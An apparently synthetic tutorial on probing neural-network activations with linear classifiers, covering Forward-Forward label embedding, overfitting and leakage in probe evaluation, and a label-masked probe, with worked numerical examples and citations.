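# Comparing learned representations with probes: training activations, test activations and label masking

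## What a probe measures and how a label can reach the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the activations of a trained neural network. Its score shows how easily they can read some property of the input, usually the class label, from those activations. People use probes to study a single network layer by layer and to compare networks that learned in different ways. Comparison is harder because some training methods write the correct label into the input, and a probe can then recover the label even if the network has recognised nothing in the picture.

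### Activations, frozen networks and the linear probe

The simplest kind of neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output of one layer is the input of the next. A layer's activation for a picture is the list of numbers it outputs when the network is given that picture, so a layer with 1,000 units produces a vector of 1,000 numbers. The layer's representation is the whole mapping from inputs to activations. Training changes the weights and therefore the representation. In a frozen network the weights no longer change, so the same picture always produces the same activation.

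Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define the probe as a linear classifier. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row per class and $b$ holds one number per class. The product $Wh + b$ gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}.$$

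For ten classes and a layer of 1,000 units, the probe has 10 × 1,000 + 10 = 10,010 adjustable numbers.

Fitting the probe means choosing $W$ and $b$ to make the cross-entropy loss small. The loss for one example is $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and the loss for a dataset is the average over its examples. For instance, if three classes have raw scores 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is then 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is correct. A probe that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, on every example.

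The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, as Alain and Bengio point out. Two linear probes fitted separately to the same activations should therefore reach about the same loss if the optimiser runs long enough. This is not guaranteed for probes with hidden layers of their own.

Every probing experiment involves two fits. The first trains the network on its own data, which sets the network's weights. For the second, researchers freeze the network, run labelled examples through it and train the probe on the resulting activations, which sets only $W$ and $b$. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the network's data the original dataset and the probe's data the probing dataset. The probe's score depends on both datasets, the network and the kind of probe. The definition allows the two datasets to overlap. In a typical arrangement for the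 second fit, described in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), researchers freeze the network, fit the probe on 80% of the labelled training split, use the other 20% to choose between settings, and report accuracy on a separate test split.

Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Like a thermometer, a probe should not change what it measures, so its errors must never alter the network's weights. Researchers who train the probe while the network is still learning therefore block the gradient from the probe to the network, which takes one instruction in the usual software.

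### What the score means

A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can predict the label from a layer's activations, rather than how much information about the label the layer contains. Alain and Bengio explain the difference using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can't contain more information about the label than earlier layers or the original picture. Yet probes on deep layers usually do better than probes on shallow ones, because the deep layers hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each block of layers in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Across the six blocks that gave the probe the same number of features (1,024), its error on validation pictures fell from 77% to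 51%.

A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of the activations can recover the label. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes this as measuring structure that is linearly accessible in the activations, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, that high accuracy means the property can be decoded from the activations, but the property may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Low accuracy can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too weak to extract it.

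### Where probes come from and why people compare networks with them

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image networks, putting a linear classifier on every layer to watch and debug one network at a time. Probes later proved useful for a different purpose, when researchers began to ask whether networks could learn well without backpropagation.

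Backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, computes the error at the output and passes it backwards through all the layers, adjusting each weight to reduce that error. A classifier trained this way normally ends in a softmax layer, so its accuracy can be measured directly from its output. Other learning rules work locally, layer by layer or connection by connection, and may produce no class scores at all. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) includes a network whose convolutional layers learn by spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule from neuroscience in which a connection changes according to when the neurons on either side of it fire. Because this rule does not train the network to classify, two further layers are trained by backpropagation to do so. The resulting 57.4% test accuracy measures how well a conventional classifier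 can use the features. With two layers, this classifier is slightly more powerful than a linear probe.

Wu, Liu and Chen make the general argument for linear readouts in *The Price of Locality* (2026), which compares backpropagation with several local methods. The methods' own classification procedures differ, and some procedures don't exist for some methods, but anyone can fit a linear classifier to the hidden features of any of them, which gives what they call a "single comparable axis". Such comparisons can reveal differences that accuracy on the training task hides. In *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), networks trained with Forward-Forward, a local method, roughly matched backpropagation on the training task but fell well behind when the researchers transferred the representation to another task.

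### Forward-Forward, step by step

Forward-Forward is the clearest example of a method that gives a network the label as part of its input. Geoffrey Hinton proposed it in December 2022, in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, as an alternative to backpropagation. It replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes on different data, and each layer adjusts its own weights without feedback from the layers above.

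MNIST, the usual test bed, consists of grey 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits with a black border, and the label goes into that border. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Ortiz Torres, Lange and Raulf, 2025) describes replacing the first pixels of the picture with the label as a one-hot vector (ten entries, with a one in the position of the digit and zeros elsewhere). *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) specifies the pixel values, with 255 (white) for the label's pixel among the first ten and 0 for the other nine. A picture of a 3 labelled 3 is a positive example, and the same picture with a randomly chosen wrong label, such as 7, is a negative example. The two examples differ in exactly two of their 784 pixels.

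To tell positive examples from negative ones, a layer has to detect whether the digit and label match. Neither is enough alone, because the same digit appears in both kinds of example and, across the dataset, each label appears about equally often in both. The method therefore works only if information about the label is present in the activations.

Each layer reduces its verdict to one number, the goodness. In the original version this is the sum of the squared activations, $g = \sum_i a_i^2$. Training pushes the goodness of positive examples above a threshold $\theta$ and that of negative examples below it. Paliotta, Alain and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward*, write the layer's loss as

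$$\ln(1 + \exp(\theta - g)) \quad \text{for a positive example,}$$

$$\ln(1 + \exp(g - \theta)) \quad \text{for a negative one.}$$

Consider a toy layer with three units and $\theta = 6$. The 3 labelled as a 3 produces the activation (2, 0, 2), with goodness 8 and a loss of 0.13. The 3 labelled as a 7 produces (2, 1, 2), with goodness 9. Goodness should be below the threshold for a wrong label, so the loss is 3.05, and training will change the layer's weights mainly to lower this goodness. Other goodness functions exist, and *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) remarks that the sum of squares had been used without being derived from a model of the activations.

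Before passing an activation to the next layer, the method divides it by its length. *Mono-Forward* (Gong, Li and Abdulla, 2025) explains that the next layer could otherwise copy the previous layer's goodness from the length of the incoming vector. Normalisation forces the next layer to use the vector's direction instead, as *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) also notes. In the toy example, (2, 0, 2) becomes roughly (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (2, 1, 2) becomes (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). Both vectors now have length 1, which removes the goodness, but they still point in different directions. Since the two inputs differed only in their label, this remaining difference is a trace of the label.

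To classify a new picture, the user runs it through the network once with each possible label. For MNIST, this means making ten copies of the picture and writing a different label on each. The user adds up the goodness of the layers for each copy and chooses the label with the highest total. Following Hinton, Paliotta and colleagues leave the first layer out of the sum because this improves the predictions. Ortiz Torres and colleagues also describe a method that needs only one pass per picture, using a softmax layer trained on the activations from the second layer upwards. This softmax layer is effectively a linear probe. Since the label is supposed to be unknown, the ten label pixels must be filled without revealing it, for example with a neutral label that favours no class.

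The choice of classification procedure alone changes the score. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, Ortiz Torres and colleagues report a test error of 48.3% when trying every label and 44.3% with the softmax layer. On MNIST, with a plain network, trying every label gave a slightly lower error, 7.2% against 8.0%. Gong and colleagues trained networks of two 1,000-unit layers with Forward-Forward and with backpropagation, and found accuracies of 97.35% and 98.69% respectively on MNIST, and 48.59% and 58.41% on CIFAR-10. Forward-Forward is clearly the weaker classifier in that comparison, but it is hard to say how much of the ten-point gap on CIFAR-10 comes from the representation and how much from picking labels by goodness until someone applies the same kind of probe to both networks.

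### Two dangers

Two mistakes with such a probe can make a network look better than it is. One is scoring the probe on the examples it was fitted to. A probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can partly memorise its data, and Alain and Bengio warn that the measurements of an overfitted probe would be meaningless. In the CIFAR-10 network of Ortiz Torres and colleagues, for example, the softmax layer's error was 20.5% on training pictures and 44.3% on test pictures. Trying every label instead gave errors of 44.8% and 48.3%. This much smaller gap suggests that most of the softmax layer's gap came from fitting that layer.

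The other danger is a probe that reads the label someone wrote into the input. In the first layer of a Forward-Forward network, the sum that goes into the ReLU is

$$W_{\text{label}}\, e_c + W_{\text{image}}\, x + b_1,$$

where $e_c$ is the one-hot vector for label $c$, $x$ is the rest of the picture and $b_1$ is the layer's bias. The first term simply picks out column $c$ of $W_{\text{label}}$. Every picture with label $c$ on it therefore gets the same shift, whatever the picture shows, and a shift common to a whole class is just what a linear probe is good at finding. In the extreme case, take entirely black pictures and write a label on each. The network then sees only ten different inputs and produces at most ten different activations per layer. Ten distinct points in a space of 1,000 dimensions are almost always linearly separable, so a probe could name the label every time, with nothing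 in the pictures to recognise. Testing on new pictures is no protection, as long as whoever prepares them writes the correct labels on those as well.

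## Fitting on training activations and scoring on test activations

Training activations are the activations a frozen network produces for examples from its own training set. Test activations come from examples that played no part in fitting either the network or the probe. The usual way to compare networks is to fit a probe on each network's training activations and score it on that network's test activations. Contamination is any influence of the scoring examples or their labels on the probe or the activations it reads, and it usually makes the score too high.

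### The procedure, step by step

For one layer of one network, the steps are as follows.

1. Freeze the network, and switch off anything that varies between passes, such as dropout, which silences random units during training.
2. Run the training set and the test set through the network, and save the layer's activation and the label for every example.
3. Set part of the training activations aside for validation (say 10,000 of MNIST's 60,000).
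4. Compute the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each unit $j$ over the remaining training activations, and replace $a_j$ by $(a_j - \mu_j)/\sigma_j$ in all three sets. Drop any unit whose output never changes.
5. Fit the probe on the remaining training activations with several strengths of regularisation, and keep the strength with the best validation accuracy.
6. Score that probe once on the test activations.

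Regularisation in step 5 usually means adding $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, which limits how closely the probe can fit individual examples. The right value depends on the layer and the number of examples, so the procedure needs a validation part. Choosing $\lambda$ by test accuracy would let the test labels influence the probe.

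Standardisation (step 4) can also contaminate the score. Suppose one unit's outputs are 2 higher on average for test pictures than for training pictures. If the researcher subtracts the training mean, the shift remains and lowers the probe's score, as it would on any new picture. Subtracting the test set's own mean would remove the shift and hide a weakness of the representation.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used almost exactly this procedure to test whether small models that answer questions about pictures encode simple facts about a traffic scene, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead. They standardised because the spread of the units' outputs differed a lot from layer to layer, which could make the probe easier to optimise on some layers than on others. Standardising only shifts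 and rescales each unit's outputs, so it can't change whether a linear probe can separate the classes. It does matter when the weights are penalised, because a unit with small outputs needs a large weight to have much effect.

For most of their questions, they fitted the probe on pictures from eight simulated towns, validated it on a ninth and tested it on a tenth, with 400, 50 and 50 pictures per class at each distance. They tuned the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) between 0.0001 and 0.5, took the test accuracy of the probe with the best validation accuracy, and repeated everything ten times. The standard deviation over the ten repeats averaged 0.02, which reflects only the randomness of the fitting, since the pictures stayed the same. With 100 test pictures and a true accuracy of 80%, the choice of pictures adds a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 percentage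 points. With MNIST's 10,000 test pictures, it would be 0.4 points.

### How well a probe fits meaningless labels

One way to check how informative a probe's training accuracy is is to replace the labels with coin tosses. No probe can then score above 50% on new examples except by luck, so any training accuracy above 50% comes from the fitting alone.

Take 1,000 activations from a layer with 2,000 units, and write the two classes as $y_i = +1$ and $y_i = -1$. A linear probe with weights $w$ gets every example right if it solves

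$$w \cdot a_i = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 1000.$$

This is a system of 1,000 equations with 2,000 unknowns. It has an exact solution for any set of labels, as long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others. The probe therefore scores 100% on the fitted examples and about 50% on new ones.

What happens with more examples than units? Thomas Cover answered this in 1965 by counting the labellings that a linear boundary can reproduce. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, with no accidental alignments among them and a boundary through the origin, the count is

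$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The formula comes from adding points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the first $N$ points extends to a new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point. Forcing the boundary through that point uses up one dimension, so this is true of $C(N, d-1)$ labellings, and

$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1).$$

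A bias counts as one extra dimension, so a probe with a bias on points in a plane has $d = 3$. For four points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that are not separable put one diagonal pair of corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

When $N \le d$, the formula gives $2^N$, so every labelling is separable. For larger $N$, the separable share equals the probability of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin, so it falls from nearly one to nearly zero over a relatively narrow range of $N$. With 2,000 units and a bias, practically every labelling of 3,600 examples is separable. The share is one half at 4,002 examples and about one in a billion at 4,400.

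The full MNIST training set, with 60,000 examples, is far beyond this limit, so a probe on 2,000 units has no hope of fitting random labels perfectly. Its score on the fitted examples is still too high. Least squares makes this easy to calculate. If $A$ is the matrix with one activation per row and $y$ is the vector of labels, the fitted values are

$$\hat{y} = Hy, \qquad H = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top.$$

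The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the leverage of example $i$, the weight that the example's own label has in its own prediction. The diagonal entries of $H$ add up to $d$, so the average leverage is $h = d/N$. For a typical example,

$$\hat{y}_i = h\,y_i + \sum_{j \ne i} h_{ij}\, y_j.$$

The first term always pushes the prediction towards the correct label. The second is a sum of random signs with mean zero. Because $H^2 = H$, the squared entries in row $i$ add up to $h_{ii}$, which leaves a variance of $h - h^2 = h(1-h)$ for the second term. Treating that term as normally distributed, the probability that the prediction has the right sign is

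$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sqrt{h(1-h)}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{h}{1-h}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,000 units and 60,000 examples, $h$ is 1/30, the square root is 0.186, and the accuracy is about 57%.

| Fitted examples (2,000 units, random labels) | Separable labellings | Least-squares accuracy on the fitted examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
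| 1,000 | all | 100% | 50% |
| 4,000 | about half | 84% | 50% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 69% | 50% |
| 60,000 | practically none | 57% | 50% |

By the same reasoning, with ten classes the score of the correct class is too high by $\sqrt{10h/(1-h)}$ standard deviations, which is 0.59 here. This raises accuracy on the fitted examples to about 22%, compared with 10% for guessing.

The inflation also depends on the width of the layer, which is a problem when comparing networks. With 60,000 examples and two random classes, a 500-unit layer would score about 54% on the fitted examples and the 2,000-unit layer about 57%, though neither contains any information about the labels. With real labels the size of the effect changes, but it still raises a wide layer's score more than a narrow one's.

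Many probing studies have far fewer examples than MNIST. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) probed the language model Llama-3.3-70B to see whether its activations just before a reply predict whether it will ask a clarifying question. Each activation had 8,192 numbers, but there were only 100 prompts. As Jalal-Kamali points out, such a probe fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal, so only scores on held-out prompts were useful.

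### Which examples should the probe learn from?

The procedure above fits the probe on the network's own training set. A researcher could instead fit it on additional labelled examples that the network was not trained on. If none are available, the researcher could cross-validate within the test set by splitting it into five parts, fitting the probe on four, scoring it on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used once for scoring.

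The choice matters because the network may have memorised its training examples. Their activations can then be easier to separate than those of new examples, and the probe may find a boundary that works only on the training examples.

A layer with two units can show the effect. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Unit A's output depends on the picture and averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, on both training and new pictures. Unit B holds memorised labels, so its output averages +3 and −3 for the two classes on training pictures but zero for both on new pictures. Both outputs vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 1.

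The best linear boundary for the training activations weights the two units in proportion to their averages, so the probe computes $a_A + 3a_B$. For a training picture of class +1, this sum averages 10 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, and the probe is right 99.9% of the time. For a new picture of the same class, the sum averages 1 with the same standard deviation, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.316)$, or 62%. A probe fitted on new pictures would ignore unit B and reach $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, on other new pictures.

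Both 62% and 84% are correct measurements. The 62% measures how well a linear classifier works on new pictures when it has to learn from the examples the network was trained on, as the network's own output layer does. The 84% measures how accessible the class is in the activations for new pictures, so it is more relevant to whether a learning rule produces features that are useful for new data. Fitting on the training set puts a network that memorises a lot at a disadvantage, which may or may not be what the comparison is meant to test.

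Memorisation also spoils the validation part if that part comes from the network's training set, as it does in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*. In the two-unit example, the validation accuracy would also be 99.9%, because unit B holds those labels too, so validation would give no reason to choose a stronger penalty.

The gap in accuracy between the fitted examples and the validation part comes from the probe's overfitting, while the gap between validation and test comes mostly from the network's memorisation, provided that the two sets hold the same kind of pictures. For instance, the softmax layer that Ortiz Torres and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 did much better on training pictures than on test pictures. A score on training pictures held back when fitting the layer would have shown how much of the gap came from each cause.

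Practical considerations mostly favour fitting on the training set, which is large, already labelled and used for most published scores. Fresh examples usually come from a portion of the training set that the researcher withholds from the network, which may make the network slightly worse. Cross-validation inside the test set needs no extra data but leaves few examples for the fit. With MNIST's 10,000 test pictures split into five parts, each probe learns from 8,000 pictures. For a 2,000-unit layer, the average leverage is then 0.25, compared with 0.03 for a fit on the 60,000 training pictures. The boundary is noisier, and the score may be lower for reasons unrelated to the representation. Scores obtained in these different ways should never appear in the same column of a table.

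A reasonable policy is to fit the probe on the training set by default, and to fit a second probe on fresh examples when the validation and test accuracies are far apart.

*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the fitting data can matter. The study examined Pi0, a network that turns camera pictures and instructions into robot movements, after it had learned a series of tasks one by one. The researchers used linear probes to predict the positions of the robot's hand and the object it was handling from Pi0's activations. They first fitted a probe on familiar scenes and scored it on other familiar scenes. They then scored the same probe on altered scenes, with changes such as a new camera angle, different lighting or a different layout. Finally, they fitted and scored a new probe within the altered scenes.

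Ruiz and colleagues measured success by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average position. The probe trained on familiar scenes and applied to altered ones had the worst of the three scores in 96.6% of comparisons for the hand and 92.9% for the object. Its median $R^2$ for the object was −1.32 on the activations that combine vision and language, so its squared error was more than twice that of guessing the average. Refitting the probe recovered accuracy in most cases, though usually not to the level of familiar scenes, so the position was still linearly accessible but in a different direction of the activation space. The study tested changes of scene rather than memorisation, and it used one network with one random seed. It still shows why a probe's failure to transfer is poor evidence that the information is missing.

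### Networks trained on wrong labels

Memorisation is easiest to study in a network that has learned labels nobody could infer from the pictures. Large networks can fit such labels almost perfectly, and Alain and Bengio had this case in mind when they warned of meaningless measurements. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) probed such networks in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* and got a surprising result.

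They replaced each training label, with a fixed probability (the corruption degree), with one drawn at random from all the classes. The draw sometimes returns the original label, so with ten classes a corruption degree of 80% changes about 72% of the labels. They trained several kinds of network on this data until accuracy on the corrupted labels reached 99 to 100%, or for 500 passes through the data. They did not use dropout, early stopping or other measures that usually limit memorisation. The test set kept its true labels.

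The probe, the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC), is fitted without minimising a loss. For each class, it applies principal component analysis to the training activations with that label and keeps the directions that account for 99% of their variation. These directions span a subspace through the origin. MASC then assigns a new activation to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with it. In the main experiment, MASC was fitted with the same corrupted labels as the network.

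At 80% corruption, a plain network trained on MNIST classified 34% of test pictures correctly, while MASC scored over 80% on its later layers. A convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) scored 25%, while MASC scored about 75% on one of its layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried eight combinations of network and dataset at four corruption degrees between 20% and 80%. In 31 of the 32 cases, MASC on at least one layer was more accurate on test pictures than the network's own output. The exception was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 20% corruption, where the network's output was more accurate by a fraction of a per cent.

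They also fitted MASC with the true training labels after training the network on the corrupted ones. Even at 100% corruption, where the network's output is no better than guessing, MASC reached 95% accuracy on the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and 69% on a layer of the Fashion-MNIST network. With AlexNet on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached only 4%.

Ketha and Ramaswamy say that the reasons for MASC's success are largely unclear to them. Simple arithmetic explains at least part of it. With ten equally common classes and 80% corruption, 28% of the pictures labelled 3 really are 3s, and each other digit makes up 8%. If the layer's activations depend only on the picture, the average activation of everything labelled 3 is

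$$0.28\,m_3 + 0.08 \sum_{k \ne 3} m_k = 0.2\,m_3 + 0.8\,\bar{m},$$

where $m_k$ is the average for the true class $k$ and $\bar{m}$ the average over all classes. The differences between the labelled averages are a fifth of their true size but point in the right directions, and with thousands of pictures per label the noise largely averages out. A probe that relies on the overall shape of each class can therefore tolerate many wrong labels. One that tries to get every training example right can't.

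Ketha and Ramaswamy's (2026) follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, supports this reading. They prove that MASC is quadratic, because it compares sums of squared projections, so its scores don't show that the classes are linearly accessible. To test for linear accessibility, they built a linear counterpart called VeLPIC, which represents each class by a single direction. It often did better than MASC, though MASC was clearly ahead in the early layers of ResNet-18. They also fitted an ordinary logistic-regression probe on the same corrupted labels, and in many layers it did worse than both. In most networks, its test accuracy in one or two layers rose early in training and then declined along with the network's own.

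Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that minimising cross-entropy on corrupted labels pulls the probe, like the network, towards the wrong answers. This happens with unit B in the two-unit example. The evidence is somewhat mixed, since their earlier paper found that logistic regression and several other probes had accuracies broadly comparable to MASC's. Still, a low score from a standard probe on a network that memorises doesn't prove that the layer's representation is poor.

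In the follow-up, MASC did much better than guessing even on untrained networks with random weights. For the MNIST network at 80% corruption, the best untrained layer beat the best trained one. The figure of over 80% therefore shows that training left much of the structure of the pictures intact while the output layer used it badly, not that the network learned good features from bad labels. In most other cases, the trained layers beat the untrained ones. When the researchers replaced the output layer's weights with VeLPIC's class directions, the networks' own test accuracy usually rose without further training, though ResNet-18 was again an exception.

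### Leaks that survive a split

Test examples can depend on the fitting examples even when the two are kept in separate files, most simply when some are near-duplicates. Suppose a researcher fits a probe on 1,000 activations with 2,000 units and random binary labels, and 10% of the test pictures are copies of fitted pictures with the same labels. The probe gets all the copies right and half of the rest, so it scores 55% even though the labels are random. A researcher can check for this by measuring the distance from each test picture to its nearest fitted picture and computing accuracy separately for close and distant ones. If removing the closest few per cent lowers the score noticeably, duplicates are a likely cause.

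Video and robot data have the same problem on a larger scale, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Suppose a researcher has 20 recorded episodes of 50 frames each and labels each episode by coin toss. If the researcher splits the 1,000 frames at random, practically every episode will have frames in both the training and test sets. The probe then only has to separate 20 tight clusters. By Cover's count, it can do this for every labelling in a wide layer, so it will score close to 100% on the test frames. It would score 50% on frames from new episodes.

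A grouped split prevents this by keeping all the frames of an episode on the same side. Ruiz and colleagues did this in their five-fold cross-validation, and Theodoridis and colleagues did something similar by reserving whole towns for testing. Running the probe with both a random and a grouped split shows the size of the leak, since the random split will give a much higher score if the probe is recognising episodes. The uncertainty of the score also depends on the number of episodes, so 1,000 frames from 20 episodes give a much less certain score than 1,000 separate pictures.

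A more common leak is to probe every layer, look at the test accuracies and report the best one. If ten layers all have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 100 examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten would on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, at about 86%. With 10,000 test examples it would be 80.6%. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the layers of one network tend to fail on the same examples. The sign of this leak is that the reported layer does worse on a new test set.

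Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by test accuracy for their main comparison. On MNIST, which has 10,000 test images, this is unlikely to have added even one percentage point, which is far too little to explain a difference between 34% and over 80%. It could matter where the layer and the network had nearly the same accuracy. In another experiment in the same paper, where they used the probe to relabel the training data, they followed the better practice of choosing the layer on 20% of the test set and reporting accuracy on the other 80%.

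When data are too scarce for a separate validation set, researchers can use nested cross-validation instead. An outer loop holds out one part of the data for scoring. An inner loop splits the remaining examples again and uses only those to choose the penalty, and also the layer if the researcher wants just one. Jalal-Kamali chose the penalty this way for the 100 prompts to Llama. Llama had responded to 42 of them with a request for clarification, so he reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.63 at the first layer and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866. The range is safer to quote than the peak, which is the best of about twenty layers scored on the same prompts.

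With so few examples it is also worth asking how often the same procedure would do as well by luck. A label-permutation test answers this directly. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, and records the score. If $b$ out of $B$ shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

Jalal-Kamali ran 200 shuffles for each layer. From layer 16 onwards, none of them matched the real score, which gives $p = 1/201$, or about 0.005. A control task also uses random labels, but it uses them to measure what the probe can learn by itself.

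If all the frames in an episode share a label, the researcher must shuffle the labels of whole episodes, not of individual frames. Otherwise the shuffled runs will score 50% while the real run benefits from the leak, and the test will appear to confirm a false result. A researcher who reports only the best layer should also take the best layer in every shuffled run.

Even a correct permutation test shows only that the activations and the labels are related. Jalal-Kamali fitted the same kind of probe on a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, that had produced none of the replies, and the probe reached 0.72. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and the activations of any competent model will reflect that.

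Leaks can also push a score below chance. This tends to happen when a researcher randomly splits a small, balanced pool of examples. For example, a researcher with ten examples of each class might hold out four of the twenty and fit on the other sixteen. If three of the four belong to class A, the fitted examples contain seven of class A and nine of class B. A probe that finds nothing useful in the activations will predict the majority class, B, which is right for only one of the four. Averaged over all possible splits, with ties counted as 50%, such a probe scores 33%. If the researcher holds out one example at a time, it scores zero because the held-out example always belongs to the class with fewer fitted examples.

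A stratified split, which keeps the class proportions equal in every part, prevents this, and Jalal-Kamali used one. Stratifying doesn't help when near-duplicates have opposite labels. Theodoridis and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed in only one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present. If one picture of a pair were in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that mostly recognises the scene would wrongly give the test picture the training picture's label. They held out whole towns, which kept both pictures of a pair in the same set.

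## Building a label-masked probe

A label-masked probe prevents the label leakage that remains after a train/test split when the inputs contain their own labels. The researcher sets the input coordinates that hold the label to zero, then recomputes all the activations used to fit and score the probe. "Label-masked probe" is a descriptive name rather than an established term.

### How the label reaches the probe

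Write the input as a label part $u$ and a data part $x$. For an MNIST picture with a label in its border, $u$ holds the ten label pixels and $x$ the other 774. The first layer computes

$$a = f(W_x x + W_u u + b),$$

where $f$ is the ReLU or a similar function. The product $W_u u$ is the shift that all examples with the same label share.

In a wide layer, a linear classifier can recover the label exactly from the sums that go into $f$. A layer with 2,000 units computes 2,000 sums from only 784 inputs, so anyone who knows the weights can solve for the inputs. If $z$ stands for the sums and $W = [W_u \; W_x]$ for all the weights together,

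$$(W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top (z - b) = \begin{pmatrix} u \\ x \end{pmatrix},$$

provided that no column of $W$ is a weighted sum of the others. The first ten rows of the matrix that multiplies $z - b$ are the weights of a linear probe that outputs the label without error. It would work just as well if the pictures were random noise.

This exact solution doesn't work when the ReLU turns negative sums into zeros, or when the layer is too narrow to provide enough sums. The probe then has to separate the label's shift from the variation caused by the pictures. How well it can do this depends on the size of the shift, and a layer with two units is enough to work out the relationship.

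Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the label part is a single number $u$, also +1 or −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the layer has no ReLU. Its outputs are

$$a_1 = 2u + n_1, \qquad a_2 = 0.5\,y + n_2.$$

The label shifts unit 1 up or down by 2, and the data shifts unit 2 by 0.5. The terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ stand for everything else that varies between pictures. They are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

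If every example carries its true label, then $u = y$, and the average activation is $m = (2, 0.5)$ for class +1 and $-m$ for class −1. The best linear boundary follows from comparing how probable an activation is under each class:

$$\ln \frac{p(a \mid +1)}{p(a \mid -1)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - m \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a + m \rVert^2 = 2\,m \cdot a = 4a_1 + a_2.$$

With enough examples, a softmax probe converges to this rule and predicts class +1 when $4a_1 + a_2$ is positive. For class +1 examples, this sum has mean 4 × 2 + 0.5 = 8.5 and standard deviation $\sqrt{16 + 1}$, or 4.12. The accuracy is therefore $\Phi(8.5/4.12) = \Phi(2.06)$, or 98.0%.

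This is the accuracy on new examples, so no train/test split will lower it. The picture contributes little to this accuracy. Even if the data contained no information about the class, so that $a_2$ were pure noise, the probe would still score $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%.

We then set $u$ to zero for all examples and fit a new probe. Unit 1 now outputs only noise, so the best rule is to classify by the sign of $a_2$, which gives an accuracy of $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69.1%. This is how well a linear classifier can tell the classes apart using what the layer extracts from the data.

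The leak does the most harm when someone compares networks. For example, if three networks have data shifts of 0, 0.5 and 1 and all have a label shift of 2, their probes score 50%, 69.1% and 84.1% with masked labels. With true labels they score 97.7%, 98.0% and 98.7%, so the range shrinks from 34 percentage points to one. True labels can even reverse the order. A network with a data shift of 1 and a label shift of only 1 scores 92.1% with true labels, below the 98.0% of the network with a data shift of 0.5, although its masked score is 15 points higher.

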